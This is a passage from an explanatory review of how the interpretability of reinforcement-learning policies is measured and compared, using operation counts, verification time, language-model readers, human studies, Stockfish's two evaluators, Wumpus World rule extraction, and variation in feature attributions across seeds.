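Without the rewriting, policies of the same class got almost the same values, however many parameters they had. This is probably because calling a library function takes a fixed amount of time, which is much longer than a small policy spends on arithmetic. By that measure, a tree with 128 nodes would be about as easy to follow as one with four, which contradicts earlier evidence that a tree's size affects how interpretable people find it.

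In the paddle game, time and size can rank policies differently. The table measures both by counting operations, instead of seconds and bytes, for four policies that make identical moves, on the usual court with 10 heights and on a court with 100.

| Policy | Steps per move, 10 heights | Steps in the whole policy, 10 heights | Steps per move, 100 heights | Steps in the whole policy, 100 heights |
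|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is b above p?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network with one unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Balanced decision tree | 4 or 5 | 18 | 7 or 8 | 198 |
| Table listing every state | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

On the usual court, the tree and the network take about the same time, but the tree is more than four times as large. On the taller court, the network is both faster and smaller. Time alone can be badly misleading, because the table of states ties for the fastest policy even though nobody would learn much from it.

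### Results from about 40,000 policies

Kohler and colleagues produced about 35,000 policies for the control problems, 5,000 for the robots and only 400 for the Atari games, so there is much less evidence about games than one would expect from the total.

Trees looked more interpretable than networks when measured by time, but measuring by size could favor networks over trees with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's argument that which model is more interpretable depends on whether a person wants to follow one decision or read the whole model.

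For each task, the researchers then tested the best-scoring policy of each class on 100 new episodes. No single class offered the best balance between reward and interpretability on every task. A small network did best in LunarLander, by either measure, and a tree did best in Pong.

None of the 15 kinds of policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 state dimensions (numbers describing the state) and 18 actions, compared with 20 dimensions and six actions in Pong. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the time and size of their policies from seven attributes of each task. The number of state dimensions was the most important attribute, with 81% of the total importance for predicting time and 36% for predicting size.

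This link exists partly because a linear policy needs one multiplication for every combination of an input and an action, which makes 6 for MountainCar, 120 for Pong and 3,240 for Seaquest. A decision tree has no such minimum. With only 16 tasks, it is also difficult to separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of the game's difficulty.

The number of dimensions also depends on how a researcher describes the game. INTERPRETER discarded most of Seaquest's features because they never change. The failure of these 15 kinds of policy does not rule out readable programs for games with many inputs. Breakout has 452 dimensions in the study's format, and in 2026 Weng's coding agent wrote a program that reached the game's maximum score.

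### Does readability cost performance?

These results contradict the claim that a more interpretable policy must play worse. In LunarLander, simplifying policies did not reduce the reward until they became very simple. Kohler and colleagues even conclude that a policy needs a minimum level of interpretability to solve Pong. That cannot hold for policies in general, because they set the passing score for each Atari game at the lower of the deep network's score and the human score, so the unreadable network they copied also passes. Their explanation, that simpler policies can generalise better, more plausibly explains why some small policies did better than larger ones.

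The pruning study found a similar pattern. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm, pruned trees sometimes earned a higher reward than the original tree. In most tasks, though, the reward declined as pruning continued and then dropped sharply.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) also got mixed results in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained trees with smooth tests and then converted them into ordinary trees. In a pole-balancing task, the converted tree scored 499.5, almost the same as a neural network's 500. In a task where drones track wildfires, it scored −36.4, better than the network's −86.7. But in LunarLander the conversion cut the tree's score from 97.9 to −88, while the network scored 88. Training methods such as SYMPOL have since removed the need for this conversion.

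A fair test also requires people to read the same policy that plays the game. Qian and colleagues report that in the Atari game RoadRunner, their distilled trees earned 99% of one network's return and 103% of another's. Those figures are for the full trees, but the printed trees stop after three levels. The results therefore support replacing the network with a full tree, but they don't show that a tree small enough to read would play as well.

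Readable policies therefore don't always get less reward, but they often do in harder tasks, at least when the policies are small and use the usual features. On the simulated robots, even the best copying method produced policies that got less reward on average than the original networks.

### Time needed to prove a property

Some researchers use the time a computer needs to verify a policy as a third proxy. A solver receives a range of states and a forbidden action, and searches for a state in that range where the policy takes the action. If it proves there is none, the policy is safe for that range and action.

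In the paddle game, a solver could check whether an agent ever moves down when the ball is at 6 or higher and its own paddle is at 5 or lower. Agent A, which follows the ball, never does. For agent B, which follows the opponent's paddle, the solver could return the counterexample b = 8, p = 3, e = 2. This exposes the shortcut, but the solver might take about as long to check either agent.

Trees are easy to verify because each leaf covers a simple range of values for every feature. In a typical network, each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes on its sum, so every extra unit can double the number of cases to check. With 32 units there could be over four billion cases, although solvers can rule out many at once. Bastani and colleagues found that verification scaled far better for trees than for deep networks. Kohler and colleagues object to using this result to compare interpretability,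 because trees and networks require very different verification software.

They therefore timed only neural networks, using 500 random questions per task and keeping the cases where the solver proved that no forbidden action could occur. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became more interpretable by their other two measures. They present this as support for those measures, but the support is limited because adding units makes a network slower to run, longer to write out and harder to verify. The three measures would therefore move together even if none of them matched human understanding.

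### Using language models as readers

Another approach is to test whether a language model can explain a program well enough for another model to rebuild it. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) introduced this score, called LINT, in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. One model explains the program in everyday language. A second sees only that explanation and a description of the programming language, and writes a new program. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon, and if it finds any, the first model has to try again. For a set of n programs, the score is

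LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(π, π′)

where π is an original program, π′ is its rebuilt version and B measures how similarly the two behave, normally from 0 to 1. The second model makes five attempts at each program, and the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 in all three roles and first tested solutions to ten ordinary programming problems. GPT-4 rebuilt every clearly written solution but none of the deliberately unreadable ones, which had won prizes in a contest for obscure code.

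They then tested 20 computer-written policies for MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals in about 94% of states. Agreement fell to 87% after the researchers added 10 useless lines to each program, and to 73% with 23. Another policy picked at random from the same set also agreed with the original in 73% of states. This is a demanding comparison because policies in that set tend to resemble one another. Policies that the model wrote without any explanation matched the originals least. For ten policies that people wrote in Java, agreement fell from 98% to 85% as the researchers added more lines.

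The score therefore detects clutter, but nobody checked it against human readers. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may draw on more knowledge of strategy games than a novice has, so a program it can interpret may still confuse the novice. Language models have also become much better at reading code since 2023, so the same cluttered program would probably score higher today without being any easier for a person to read.

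A policy can also get a perfect score without anyone understanding its main idea. The explaining model could describe the paddle game's staircase tree one test at a time in plain words, such as "if your paddle is above 9, move it down". The instructions discourage line-by-line explanations, but the automatic check only detects jargon. The second model could rebuild the tree exactly from such a list, even though the list omits the main idea, which is to follow the ball.

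### What people managed to work out

Silva and colleagues tested readability with 15 people. Each person was given a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network for balancing a pole on a cart, and worked out which action each policy would take in five states. The researchers simplified the network by reducing each weight to one of two values and removing its nonlinear functions. Participants still rated the tree and the rule list as significantly more interpretable and usable, and finished both significantly faster. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The researchers report ratings and times but not how many answers were correct.

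*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports that, in two driving simulations, participants worked out a decision tree's output more accurately and quickly than a neural network's. Results were similar whether the tree was written as a paragraph or drawn as a diagram.

The best check on the time measure comes from a study outside games, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019). It asked 1,000 people to calculate the yes-or-no output of three kinds of model. Participants then had to predict the output after a small change to one input, without redoing the calculation step by step. The results cover the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

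| Model | Correct output | Correct after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

The researchers also counted the operations a computer performs for each answer. In one tree, an answer that required five tests took 17 operations, and one that required ten took 32. This count is close to what Kohler and colleagues measure when they time a rewritten policy.

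People also took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. The number of operations was clearly linked to accuracy only for trees. Slack and colleagues cite six studies by Lage and others, with 900 participants in total, which also found that more complex rules increased response times but had no significant effect on accuracy. The time measure is therefore a reasonable guide to how long a person will need, but a weaker guide to whether they will answer correctly.

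It is also unclear whether the number of operations explains the gap between trees and networks. The networks always needed more operations than the weighted sums, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the amount of arithmetic from the effect of the kind of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed around 100 operations, but no participant saw a tree that required as many.

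Studies with people provide much less support for the size measure. Participants in these studies worked out one output at a time, which tests whether they can follow a single decision. To test the size measure, they would have to read a whole policy and then, for example, describe its strategy or find a mistake. Without such tests, the finding that a small network can be more interpretable than a tree by size shows only that the network can take up fewer bytes.

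Both measures also leave out meaning. Replacing b with e in the reference rule changes neither the time nor the size, but it turns an agent that follows the ball into one that follows the opponent. Giving the features meaningless names would also leave the time unchanged.

In a study by Qian and colleagues, 50 people worked out a Ms Pacman agent's action from a decision tree whose features had no meaningful names. The four published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts with a test on feature 13, so a reader cannot trace the questions through it. Participants saw only one kind of policy, so the study provides no comparison between trees and other policies.

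### Guessing what an agent wants

People might need an explanation to show an agent's goal as well as its calculations. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could tell what an agent had learned to pursue. They trained four deep agents to play Ms Pacman with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

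Each of the 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind by choosing one of the four goals, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Participants also rated how well they had understood each kind, from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
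| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video helped participants do better than guessing for all four goals, though their accuracy still ranged from about 41% for the dot-eater to 69% for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts. The reward forecast helped mostly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, which participants identified about half the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign.

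SARFA had helped chess players solve puzzles in the study by Puri and colleagues, but here the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. The two results are compatible because the usefulness of an explanation depends on the question a person has to answer. A map of the pieces behind a single good move is a useful hint in a puzzle, but people can learn little about where Ms Pacman is heading from a map of what affects her next step.

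Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although they identified the right goal about half as often with it. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on that sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. This is a reason to give ratings less weight than correct answers in other studies too, including the one by Silva and colleagues. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that four questions per explanation is a small number.

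The sentence about the next action also shows that length is a limited measure of interpretability. It was probably the quickest of the four explanations to read, but it contained too little information to reveal the goal. The video was the most useful, but it doesn't show how the network calculates its actions. Videos of agents A and B in their training games would look identical, so a viewer could correctly name the goal of both and still not know that one of them ignores the ball.

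## A hand-written and a learned agent explained side by side

A hand-written agent and a learned one usually differ in several ways, including inputs, search and strength. For some years the chess engine Stockfish allowed a cleaner comparison because it contained both a hand-written evaluation function and a small neural network, and the same search could use either one to score positions.

### Stockfish's two evaluators

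The hand-written evaluator is a linear function that sums thirteen concepts. Each concept is a formula that gives one side's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The concepts need no further weights because developers had already tuned the scale of each formula. If material is +300, king safety −120, mobility +20 and the rest 0, the score is +200, an advantage of two pawns.

Material counts the pieces, with adjustments for where they stand. Imbalance adds points for certain combinations, such as a pair of bishops, and "winnable" lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win. Five concepts cover passed pawns (those with no enemy pawn in their way), mobility, space, threats and king safety. The other five score how well the pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens are placed.

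The neural evaluator is called NNUE, an abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network" written backwards. Programmers first used it for the Japanese game shogi. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced its addition to the chess engine in August 2020 and explains that the network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, searched to a moderate depth. The network immediately made the engine about 80 Elo points stronger. Stockfish 12 used it by default but kept the hand-written function. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the engine began to use the network only when material was fairly even, and the hand-written function otherwise.

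The network's input records each piece's square together with the king's position. After a shared first layer, the calculation goes through one of eight branches, whose number is (pieces on the board − 1) / 4, rounded down. A full board of 32 pieces uses branch 7, and an endgame with ten pieces uses branch 2. Each branch has its own weights, so the same feature can affect the evaluation differently as pieces leave the board. The network is tiny compared with deep policies, but nobody can read it as a list of chess concepts.

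### Fitting the same formula to both

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two evaluators in Stockfish 14.1. They took 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero and scored each one with both evaluators, without any search. They then fitted a linear surrogate model to each set of scores:

g(s) = w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + w₁₃c₁₃(s)

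Here s is a position, the c's are the thirteen hand-written concepts, and the regression chooses the weights w. The measure of fidelity is r², the share of the variation in an evaluator's scores that the surrogate reproduces:

r² = 1 − Σ(f(s) − g(s))² / Σ(f(s) − average score)²

where f(s) is the evaluator's own score. The surrogate had an r² of 0.999 for the hand-written evaluator. This only confirms that the method works, since that evaluator is the sum of the same thirteen concepts. For the network, r² was 0.497, so the concepts explained about half of the variation.

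The researchers also calculated a Shapley value for each concept. The payoff v(S) was the r² of a surrogate that used only the concepts in S, so a concept's Shapley value is its average contribution to the fit.

| Concept | Hand-written | Network | Share of the network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55% |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 3% |
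| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5% |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7% |
| Other eight concepts | 0.073 | 0.036 | 5% |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material and more on dynamic concepts such as passed pawns. The claim about dynamic concepts is better supported than the claim about material. Material gets less credit for the network mainly because the thirteen concepts together explain less of its output. Material's share of the total credit is almost the same, at 55% for the network and 57% for the hand-written evaluator. King safety differs far more, with 3% against 9%.

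The network's credits also have an unexplained discrepancy. Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full surrogate, and the hand-written column does, at 1.000. The network's column adds up to 0.749, but its surrogate's r² is 0.497. The credits may come from a different fit, in which the concepts explained three-quarters of the variation.

A lower weight does not always mean less credit. "Winnable" has a lower weight in the network's surrogate than in the hand-written evaluator's, yet it gets more credit. This may be because it overlaps with other concepts. In the paddle game, suppose e equals b in almost every state. A regression fitted to agent A's score, b − p, gives e a weight of 0, because b already supplies the information. But e alone predicts the score nearly as well as b alone, so the two get almost equal Shapley credit. The Shapley value differs from the weight because it also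 counts what a concept could contribute without the others, not just what it adds when they are all present.

### Piece values

A second surrogate used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing a piece's weight by the weight for pawns gives that piece's value in pawns. The hand-written evaluator's values were slightly higher than the usual textbook values, especially for the queen, and the network's were slightly lower. For both evaluators, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the board emptied.

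The fitting method affects these numbers a little. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, minimised absolute errors because they found that squared errors made piece values look too low. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both and got slightly lower values with squared errors, but the difference between the two evaluators remained.

Pálsson infers from the lower values that the network gives more weight to other things, such as the position of the pieces. The ratios alone cannot show this, because a queen would still be worth the same number of pawns if the network halved the value of every piece, pawns included.

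### Forks and promotions without search

The researchers then looked for positions in which the two evaluators gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. In one, White has a rook, a knight and four pawns against two rooks and five pawns. White is behind in material, but the knight can move to attack the black king and a rook at once. Only the network's score favoured White.

In another position, White has two pawns and Black has one. Each side has a pawn two steps from promotion, and it is Black's turn. Black promotes first, and the new queen gives check, so White must answer it instead of promoting. The network scored the position in Black's favour without searching ahead. The hand-written evaluator would have needed a search to reach the same result.

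In two more positions, one side is attacking the other's king. The hand-written score favoured the attacker in both, mostly because of its king-safety term. The network slightly favoured the defender, which Pálsson and Björnsson consider correct.

The network may be able to do this because of its training data. If it learns from scores produced by a search, training rewards it for recognising positions where a fork is one move away. McGrath and colleagues had found similar abilities in AlphaZero's network and attributed them to its learning to predict good moves as well as values. Stockfish's network predicts only a value, so a network can develop these abilities without learning to predict moves.

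These examples show what the network can do, but Pálsson and Björnsson chose them by hand and do not report how many of the disagreements the network got right.

### When the vocabulary comes from one agent

The surrogate describes both evaluators using concepts that programmers wrote for the hand-written one. A low score for the network on a concept can therefore mean that the network does not use that concept, or that it represents the same idea differently.

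The paddle game shows why the weights cannot settle this. Suppose a researcher explains several agents using only b and p, the two features that agent A reads, and fits the formula to each agent over all 1,000 states. The formula fits agent A perfectly. For agent B, which scores e − p, the best fit gives p a weight of −1 and b a weight of 0, with an r² of 0.5. The weight of 0 is correct because B ignores the ball. The unexplained half of the variance in B's score comes from the opponent's paddle, e, which the formula leaves out.

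Another agent scores |b − 5.5| − p, so its score depends on the ball's distance from the middle of the court. The best formula again gives p a weight of −1 and b a weight of 0, because the score rises equally whether the ball moves up or down from the middle. The formula therefore has the same weights as B's, even though this agent uses the ball's height in every state.

Pálsson and Björnsson believe that the network represents king safety differently from the hand-written formula. They argue that the network could not judge attacks correctly without assessing the danger to the king, so it must have found a better way to do this than the formula. The positions they found make this plausible. A more direct test would be to move the pawns that shelter a king to other squares, keep the material the same, and compare how much each evaluator's score changes.

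They also used linear probes to predict the hand-written concepts from the network's activity. The probes were most accurate for material and least accurate for threats and king safety. Every concept was easier to predict after the first hidden layer than from the input, though the probe's r² more than quadrupled for "winnable" and hardly rose for space. Passed pawns and "winnable" became easier to predict as pieces left the board.

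A probe for king safety tests whether the network's activity contains the score that the hand-written formula would give, so the probe's low accuracy could mean either of the same two things as the low Shapley value.

Pálsson and Björnsson probed only the first hidden layer, partly because the calculation splits into eight branches after it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined more layers in a different kind of chess network, a transformer. Early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers did so less accurately. Accuracy also fell in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions in which memorised openings are useless. The study describes the deeper representations as alien, though they might contain familiar ideas in a form that the chosen concepts do not capture.

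Nobody can repeat the comparison inside the current engine, because Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluator. That version also added a second, quicker network for easily decided positions. Stockfish 18 gave the main network inputs that indicate which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a single network again, with fewer threat inputs and new ones for pairs of pawns. The 2023 results therefore describe an older network that had to derive threats from the positions of the pieces. In the newer networks, a probe might find a threat only because the programmers had put it in the input.

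### Comparing rules in Wumpus World

Another way to compare two agents is to turn both into the same kind of surrogate. *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues, 2024) does this for Wumpus World, a game on a four-by-four grid with three pits, a monster called the Wumpus and a bar of gold. The player has to fetch the gold and climb out at the starting square. A breeze means a neighbouring square has a pit, a stench means the Wumpus is on a neighbouring square, and a glitter means the gold is on the player's own square.

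One agent is a hand-written logic program that records which squares are safe, possibly dangerous or certainly dangerous. If it detects a breeze and only one neighbouring square could hold a pit, it marks that square as a pit. It then works through an ordered list of rules, such as grabbing the gold if it glitters and moving ahead if the next square is safe and unvisited.

The other three agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the return from each action and normally choose the action with the highest estimate. The basic one had ordinary rewards. The explorative one earned more for visiting new squares and lost less for dying. The third had the same rewards as the explorative agent, plus a memory consisting of maps of where it had detected breezes, stenches and walls.

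The researchers recorded each agent's games and fitted a decision tree to its actions. Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf became a rule. To compare two rules, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of conditions the rules share divided by the number of different conditions in the two combined:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, under one rule from the logic agent's tree, the agent grabs the gold if there is a breeze, a glitter and no bump against a wall. Under a rule from the memory agent's tree, the agent grabs it if there is a breeze and a glitter. The two rules share two of three conditions, so J is 2/3, or 0.67. The researchers counted rules as matching if J was at least 0.6.

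| Agent | Games won | Rules in its tree | Rules that match the logic agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 31.5% | 12 | 4 |
| Explorative network | 38.0% | 12 | 5 |
| Network with memory | 45.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic program | 50.8% | 9 | – |

Pawlicki and colleagues conclude that the networks' rules only partly overlap with the logic agent's, and that greater overlap is associated with better play.

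### Do the differences lie in the agents or in the trees?

The trees predicted only about 70% of the agents' decisions in games held back for testing. Pawlicki and colleagues acknowledge that the rules give a partial and possibly biased picture of the networks. We can see how serious this is by comparing the logic agent's tree with its real program. The tree received only what the agent could currently perceive, not the agent's record of safe squares.

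One rule in that tree makes the agent turn if it is on the starting square without the gold and senses no breeze or bump. The game never places a pit or the Wumpus next to the start, so this rule applies on the first move. Turning changes none of these conditions, so the rule applies again. An agent that followed the tree would spin on the starting square until time ran out, but the real program wins half of its games.

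The memory agent's tree has nearly the same rule, but also requires no stench and no glitter. The two rules share four of six conditions, so they count as one of the seven matches. This match probably arises because both trees lack the agents' memory, and it cannot show how either agent gets to the gold.

The measure can also miss real agreement. One rule in the basic network's tree is to grab the gold if there is a glitter and no stench. The closest grabbing rule for the logic agent has those two conditions and three more, so J is 0.4 and the rules do not count as a match, even though both agents are picking up the gold when they find it. The extra conditions depend on which tests the tree-fitting algorithm happened to place higher in the tree.

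In the paddle game, two trees fitted to the same agent could contain different rules. One might have the rule "if b is above 5 and p is not, move up", and the other the same rule with e in place of b. These rules give the same action in every training state, but they share only one of three distinct conditions, so their similarity is 0.33. A fair comparison would therefore also report how similar two trees fitted to the same agent are.

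Pawlicki and colleagues do not report such a check, but their results contain a hint of what it would show. The logic agent's tree had nine rules in the main comparison and seven in a second experiment on a grid of the same size. The program had not changed, so the difference must come from the recorded games or the fitting. The second experiment also covered larger grids:

| Grid | Rules in the memory agent's tree | Matching rules | Memory agent's wins | Logic agent's wins |
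|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 15 | 7 | 43.7% | 50.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 16 | 12 | 27.6% | 55.6% |
| 6 × 6 | 17 | 15 | 19.4% | 60.5% |
| 7 × 7 | 17 | 16 | 15.2% | 64.4% |

On the largest grid, almost all the rules match, yet the logic agent wins more than four times as often. This contradicts the idea that greater overlap goes with better play. The extracted rules do not capture what makes the logic agent stronger, which is probably its record of safe squares.

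The agents themselves also differ in ways that are visible from their recorded actions, without any tree. After bumping into a wall, the basic network turned only 83 times out of 2,030 and otherwise walked into the wall again. The logic program turns whenever a wall is known to be ahead. Pawlicki and colleagues suggest that the network kept walking into the wall because the penalty for that is only 5 points, while turning might lead it into a pit, where the penalty is 1,000.

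## Comparing explanations across training setups

Feature rankings, like the trees fitted to the Wumpus World program, can change while the agent stays the same.

The evolved paddle player moves up when 0.9b − p + 0.65 is above zero, where b is the ball's height and p is the paddle's. Researchers often rank features by their average absolute Shapley value. If missing heights are filled in independently and every height from 1 to 10 is equally likely, the paddle ranks above the ball, with an average of 2.5 compared with 2.25.

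Suppose a second researcher leaves both agents' formulas unchanged but records games in which the paddle only visits heights 4 to 7. The paddle's average height is still 5.5, but its average distance from 5.5 falls from 2.5 to 1.0, and p's average credit falls in proportion. The ball still gets 2.25 and now ranks first. For agent A, which scores b − p, the ball and paddle used to tie at 2.5 each, but now the ball gets 2.5 and the paddle 1.0.

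Agents from different training setups usually visit different states. If each agent's feature ranking is computed from its own games, a difference between the rankings may reflect the states the agents visited, how they use the features, or both.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The change in the paddle example comes entirely from the evaluation states, where the researcher calculates the credits. If heights 4 to 7 had served only as the background distribution, p's average credit would have stayed at 2.5. One remedy is to pool an equal number of states from each agent's games and explain every agent on the whole pool. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar idea to compare separate training runs of one algorithm, measuring the runs on the mix of states they visit. They point out that this mix can differ between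 algorithms, so a comparison of two algorithms needs one pool for both.

A pool of game states includes some that certain agents never reach, and a network may behave erratically in them. It therefore helps to report results from each agent's own games as well, as long as readers know that the two sets of results measure different things.

The background distribution also has to match. Suppose the evaluation states cover all ten paddle heights, but the background contains only heights 1 to 4. The average background height is 2.5, and p's average credit for agent A rises from 2.5 to 3.4. The rule for filling in missing features must be the same too, since independent and conditional filling can give the same agent different credits.

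Each feature must mean the same thing for every agent. If one agent receives b and p and another receives only b − p, we cannot match up their credits. This is a common problem with deep policies, because researchers sometimes explain them in terms of units inside the network, and those units have different roles in each training run.

Credits depend on which output is explained and on its scale. An agent that scores 2b − 2p makes the same moves as agent A, but its credits are twice as large. Dividing each credit by the total removes this difference, but it does not make an explanation of a move comparable with an explanation of an estimated return. Trees often output only an action, while some networks output probabilities and others output estimated returns. All of them choose a move, so a comparison across different kinds of agent can explain that move, coded as 1 for up and 0 for down.

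Playing strength is harder to match, but worth matching. An explanation of a weak agent's moves may assign little importance to the ball simply because the agent has not yet learned to follow it. Comparing that agent with a strong one trained by another algorithm would confuse the algorithm's effect with the effect of how much each agent has learned.

### Measuring how similar two explanations are

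Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. With n features and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's positions in the two rankings. The evolved player's order was p, b, e in the first set of games and b, p, e in the second. Two features moved by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, although the agent is the same. With only three features, half of all pairs of random rankings would score 0.5 or more, so the measure is more useful with longer lists.

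For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom called the top features the most critical information in an explanation. Their feature agreement measure is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the evolved player's two rankings, it is 0% when k is 1 and 100% when k is 2. Rank agreement, a stricter measure that also requires the features to be in the same positions, is 0% in both cases.

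Neither measure captures the direction of an effect. An agent that scores p − b moves away from the ball, but the average sizes of its credits are identical to agent A's. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) includes a measure that counts a shared top feature only if its credit has the same sign in both explanations. Agent A and the agent that moves away would score zero on this measure in any one state.

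Action agreement, the share of states in which two agents choose the same move, compares their behaviour directly. Agent A and the agent that runs away agree in only 10% of states, those where the ball and paddle are level. Agents A and B agree in every training state but in only 67% of all possible states, so the choice of states matters here too. Hussing and colleagues add that a constant policy would be perfectly consistent. Two agents that always move up would agree in every state without having learned anything, so researchers should report action agreement together with the game score.

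Another approach is to alter the same input feature for every agent and count how often the move changes. The results in the table come from taking the 100 training states of the paddle game and replacing one height with each height from 1 to 10 in turn. The last column shows the results of changing b and e together, keeping them equal.

| Agent | b altered | p altered | e altered | b and e altered together |
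|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rule | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Balanced tree whose top test is "is e above 5?" | 18% | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Evolved network | 28% | 38% | 0% | 28% |
| Deep policy that follows the opponent's paddle | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Altering e alone reveals the deep policy's shortcut and the tree's partial reliance on the opponent. Altering b and e together keeps the states familiar but makes the rule, the tree and the deep policy look the same. This measure counts moves, so it does not depend on the scale of an agent's output.

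### How much explanations vary between seeds

The random seed sets the starting weights and other chance events in training, so two agents trained with the same algorithm but different seeds can have different explanations. A difference in explanations between two algorithms means little unless it is larger than the differences between seeds within each algorithm.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to play a taxi game by copying the same expert from the same data, changing only the random seed. The taxi had to complete five trips without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, which works through every state a policy can reach, they found that 82 of the networks always succeeded and behaved identically. These networks' gradient-based feature rankings still differed.

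The published table lists 21 of these networks, with nine different rankings of ten features. The two least similar rankings have a correlation of 0.85, and the same five features are in the top half for all 21 networks. The disagreement is therefore modest, though the table omits any ranking found in only one network. In this game, a correlation of 0.9 between agents from two algorithms would not be evidence that the algorithms differ.

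Every ranking in the table also puts a feature called "done" first. This feature presumably records whether the game has ended. If so, it never changes while the taxi is driving. It can still rank first because a gradient measures what would happen if a feature changed, even if it never does.

Five networks that behaved identically over five trips performed differently when Gross and colleagues tested them over seven, with chances of success of 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. The researchers left it to later work to determine how differences in attribution relate to such failures.

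Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because each run collects its own data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and others showed in 2018 that changing only the random seed could produce learning curves that did not overlap. Comparing agents' internal representations raises a related problem. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that how well these representations agree across seeds can depend on the policies the agents reached. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) examines one Minecraft agent and compares its position to that of a behavioural biology lab "with a single rat".

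*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a small example from outside games of how to check a difference against this variation. It trained policies with two kinds of reward and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their reasoning. Three runs with an accuracy reward scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and three with a faithfulness reward scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The averages, 0.029 and 0.084, seem to show a clear advantage for the faithfulness reward.

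Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in five of these the second group's average is at least as high as the one observed. A random division would therefore produce a gap this large in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Even a perfect separation would occur in one of the 20 divisions, compared with one of 252 if each group had five runs.

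The amount of variation between runs can depend on the algorithm. Hussing and colleagues developed a method that makes a policy more random wherever two value estimates from the same run disagree, and less random as the estimates converge. On 18 simulated control tasks, it made separate runs behave far more alike without lowering their performance. A comparison that includes such an algorithm should measure the variation for each algorithm separately.

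### Evolution and gradient training in Atari games

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) is one of the more carefully controlled comparisons between evolved and gradient-trained agents. It covers seven algorithms and 55 Atari games, with at least three training runs for each combination. A2C and IMPALA use gradients to adjust the policy directly, while DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X use them to learn the value of each action. ES and Deep GA are evolutionary.

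All the agents receive the same four greyscale frames and have the same layers of image filters, but their output layers differ. For most algorithms, researchers can choose a saved copy of an agent by training time, number of frames or human-level score. They can also load the network as it was before training. For DQN and Rainbow, which came from another collection, only the final agents were available.

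In the gradient-trained agents, the image filters that read the screen usually had larger weights for the current frame than for earlier frames. The evolved agents' filters showed no such pattern. ES also penalises large weights, so Such and colleagues could rule out such a penalty as the whole explanation. They used random filters as a control. The evolved filters may lack the pattern because evolution changed the starting filters very little. Comparing each evolved agent with its own untrained network would test this.

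The published figures average three runs per algorithm over a sample of games. Such and colleagues report that the pattern also appears in individual games, but they do not test whether the gap between algorithms is larger than the variation between runs would explain. The evidence therefore suggests a real difference but does not establish one.

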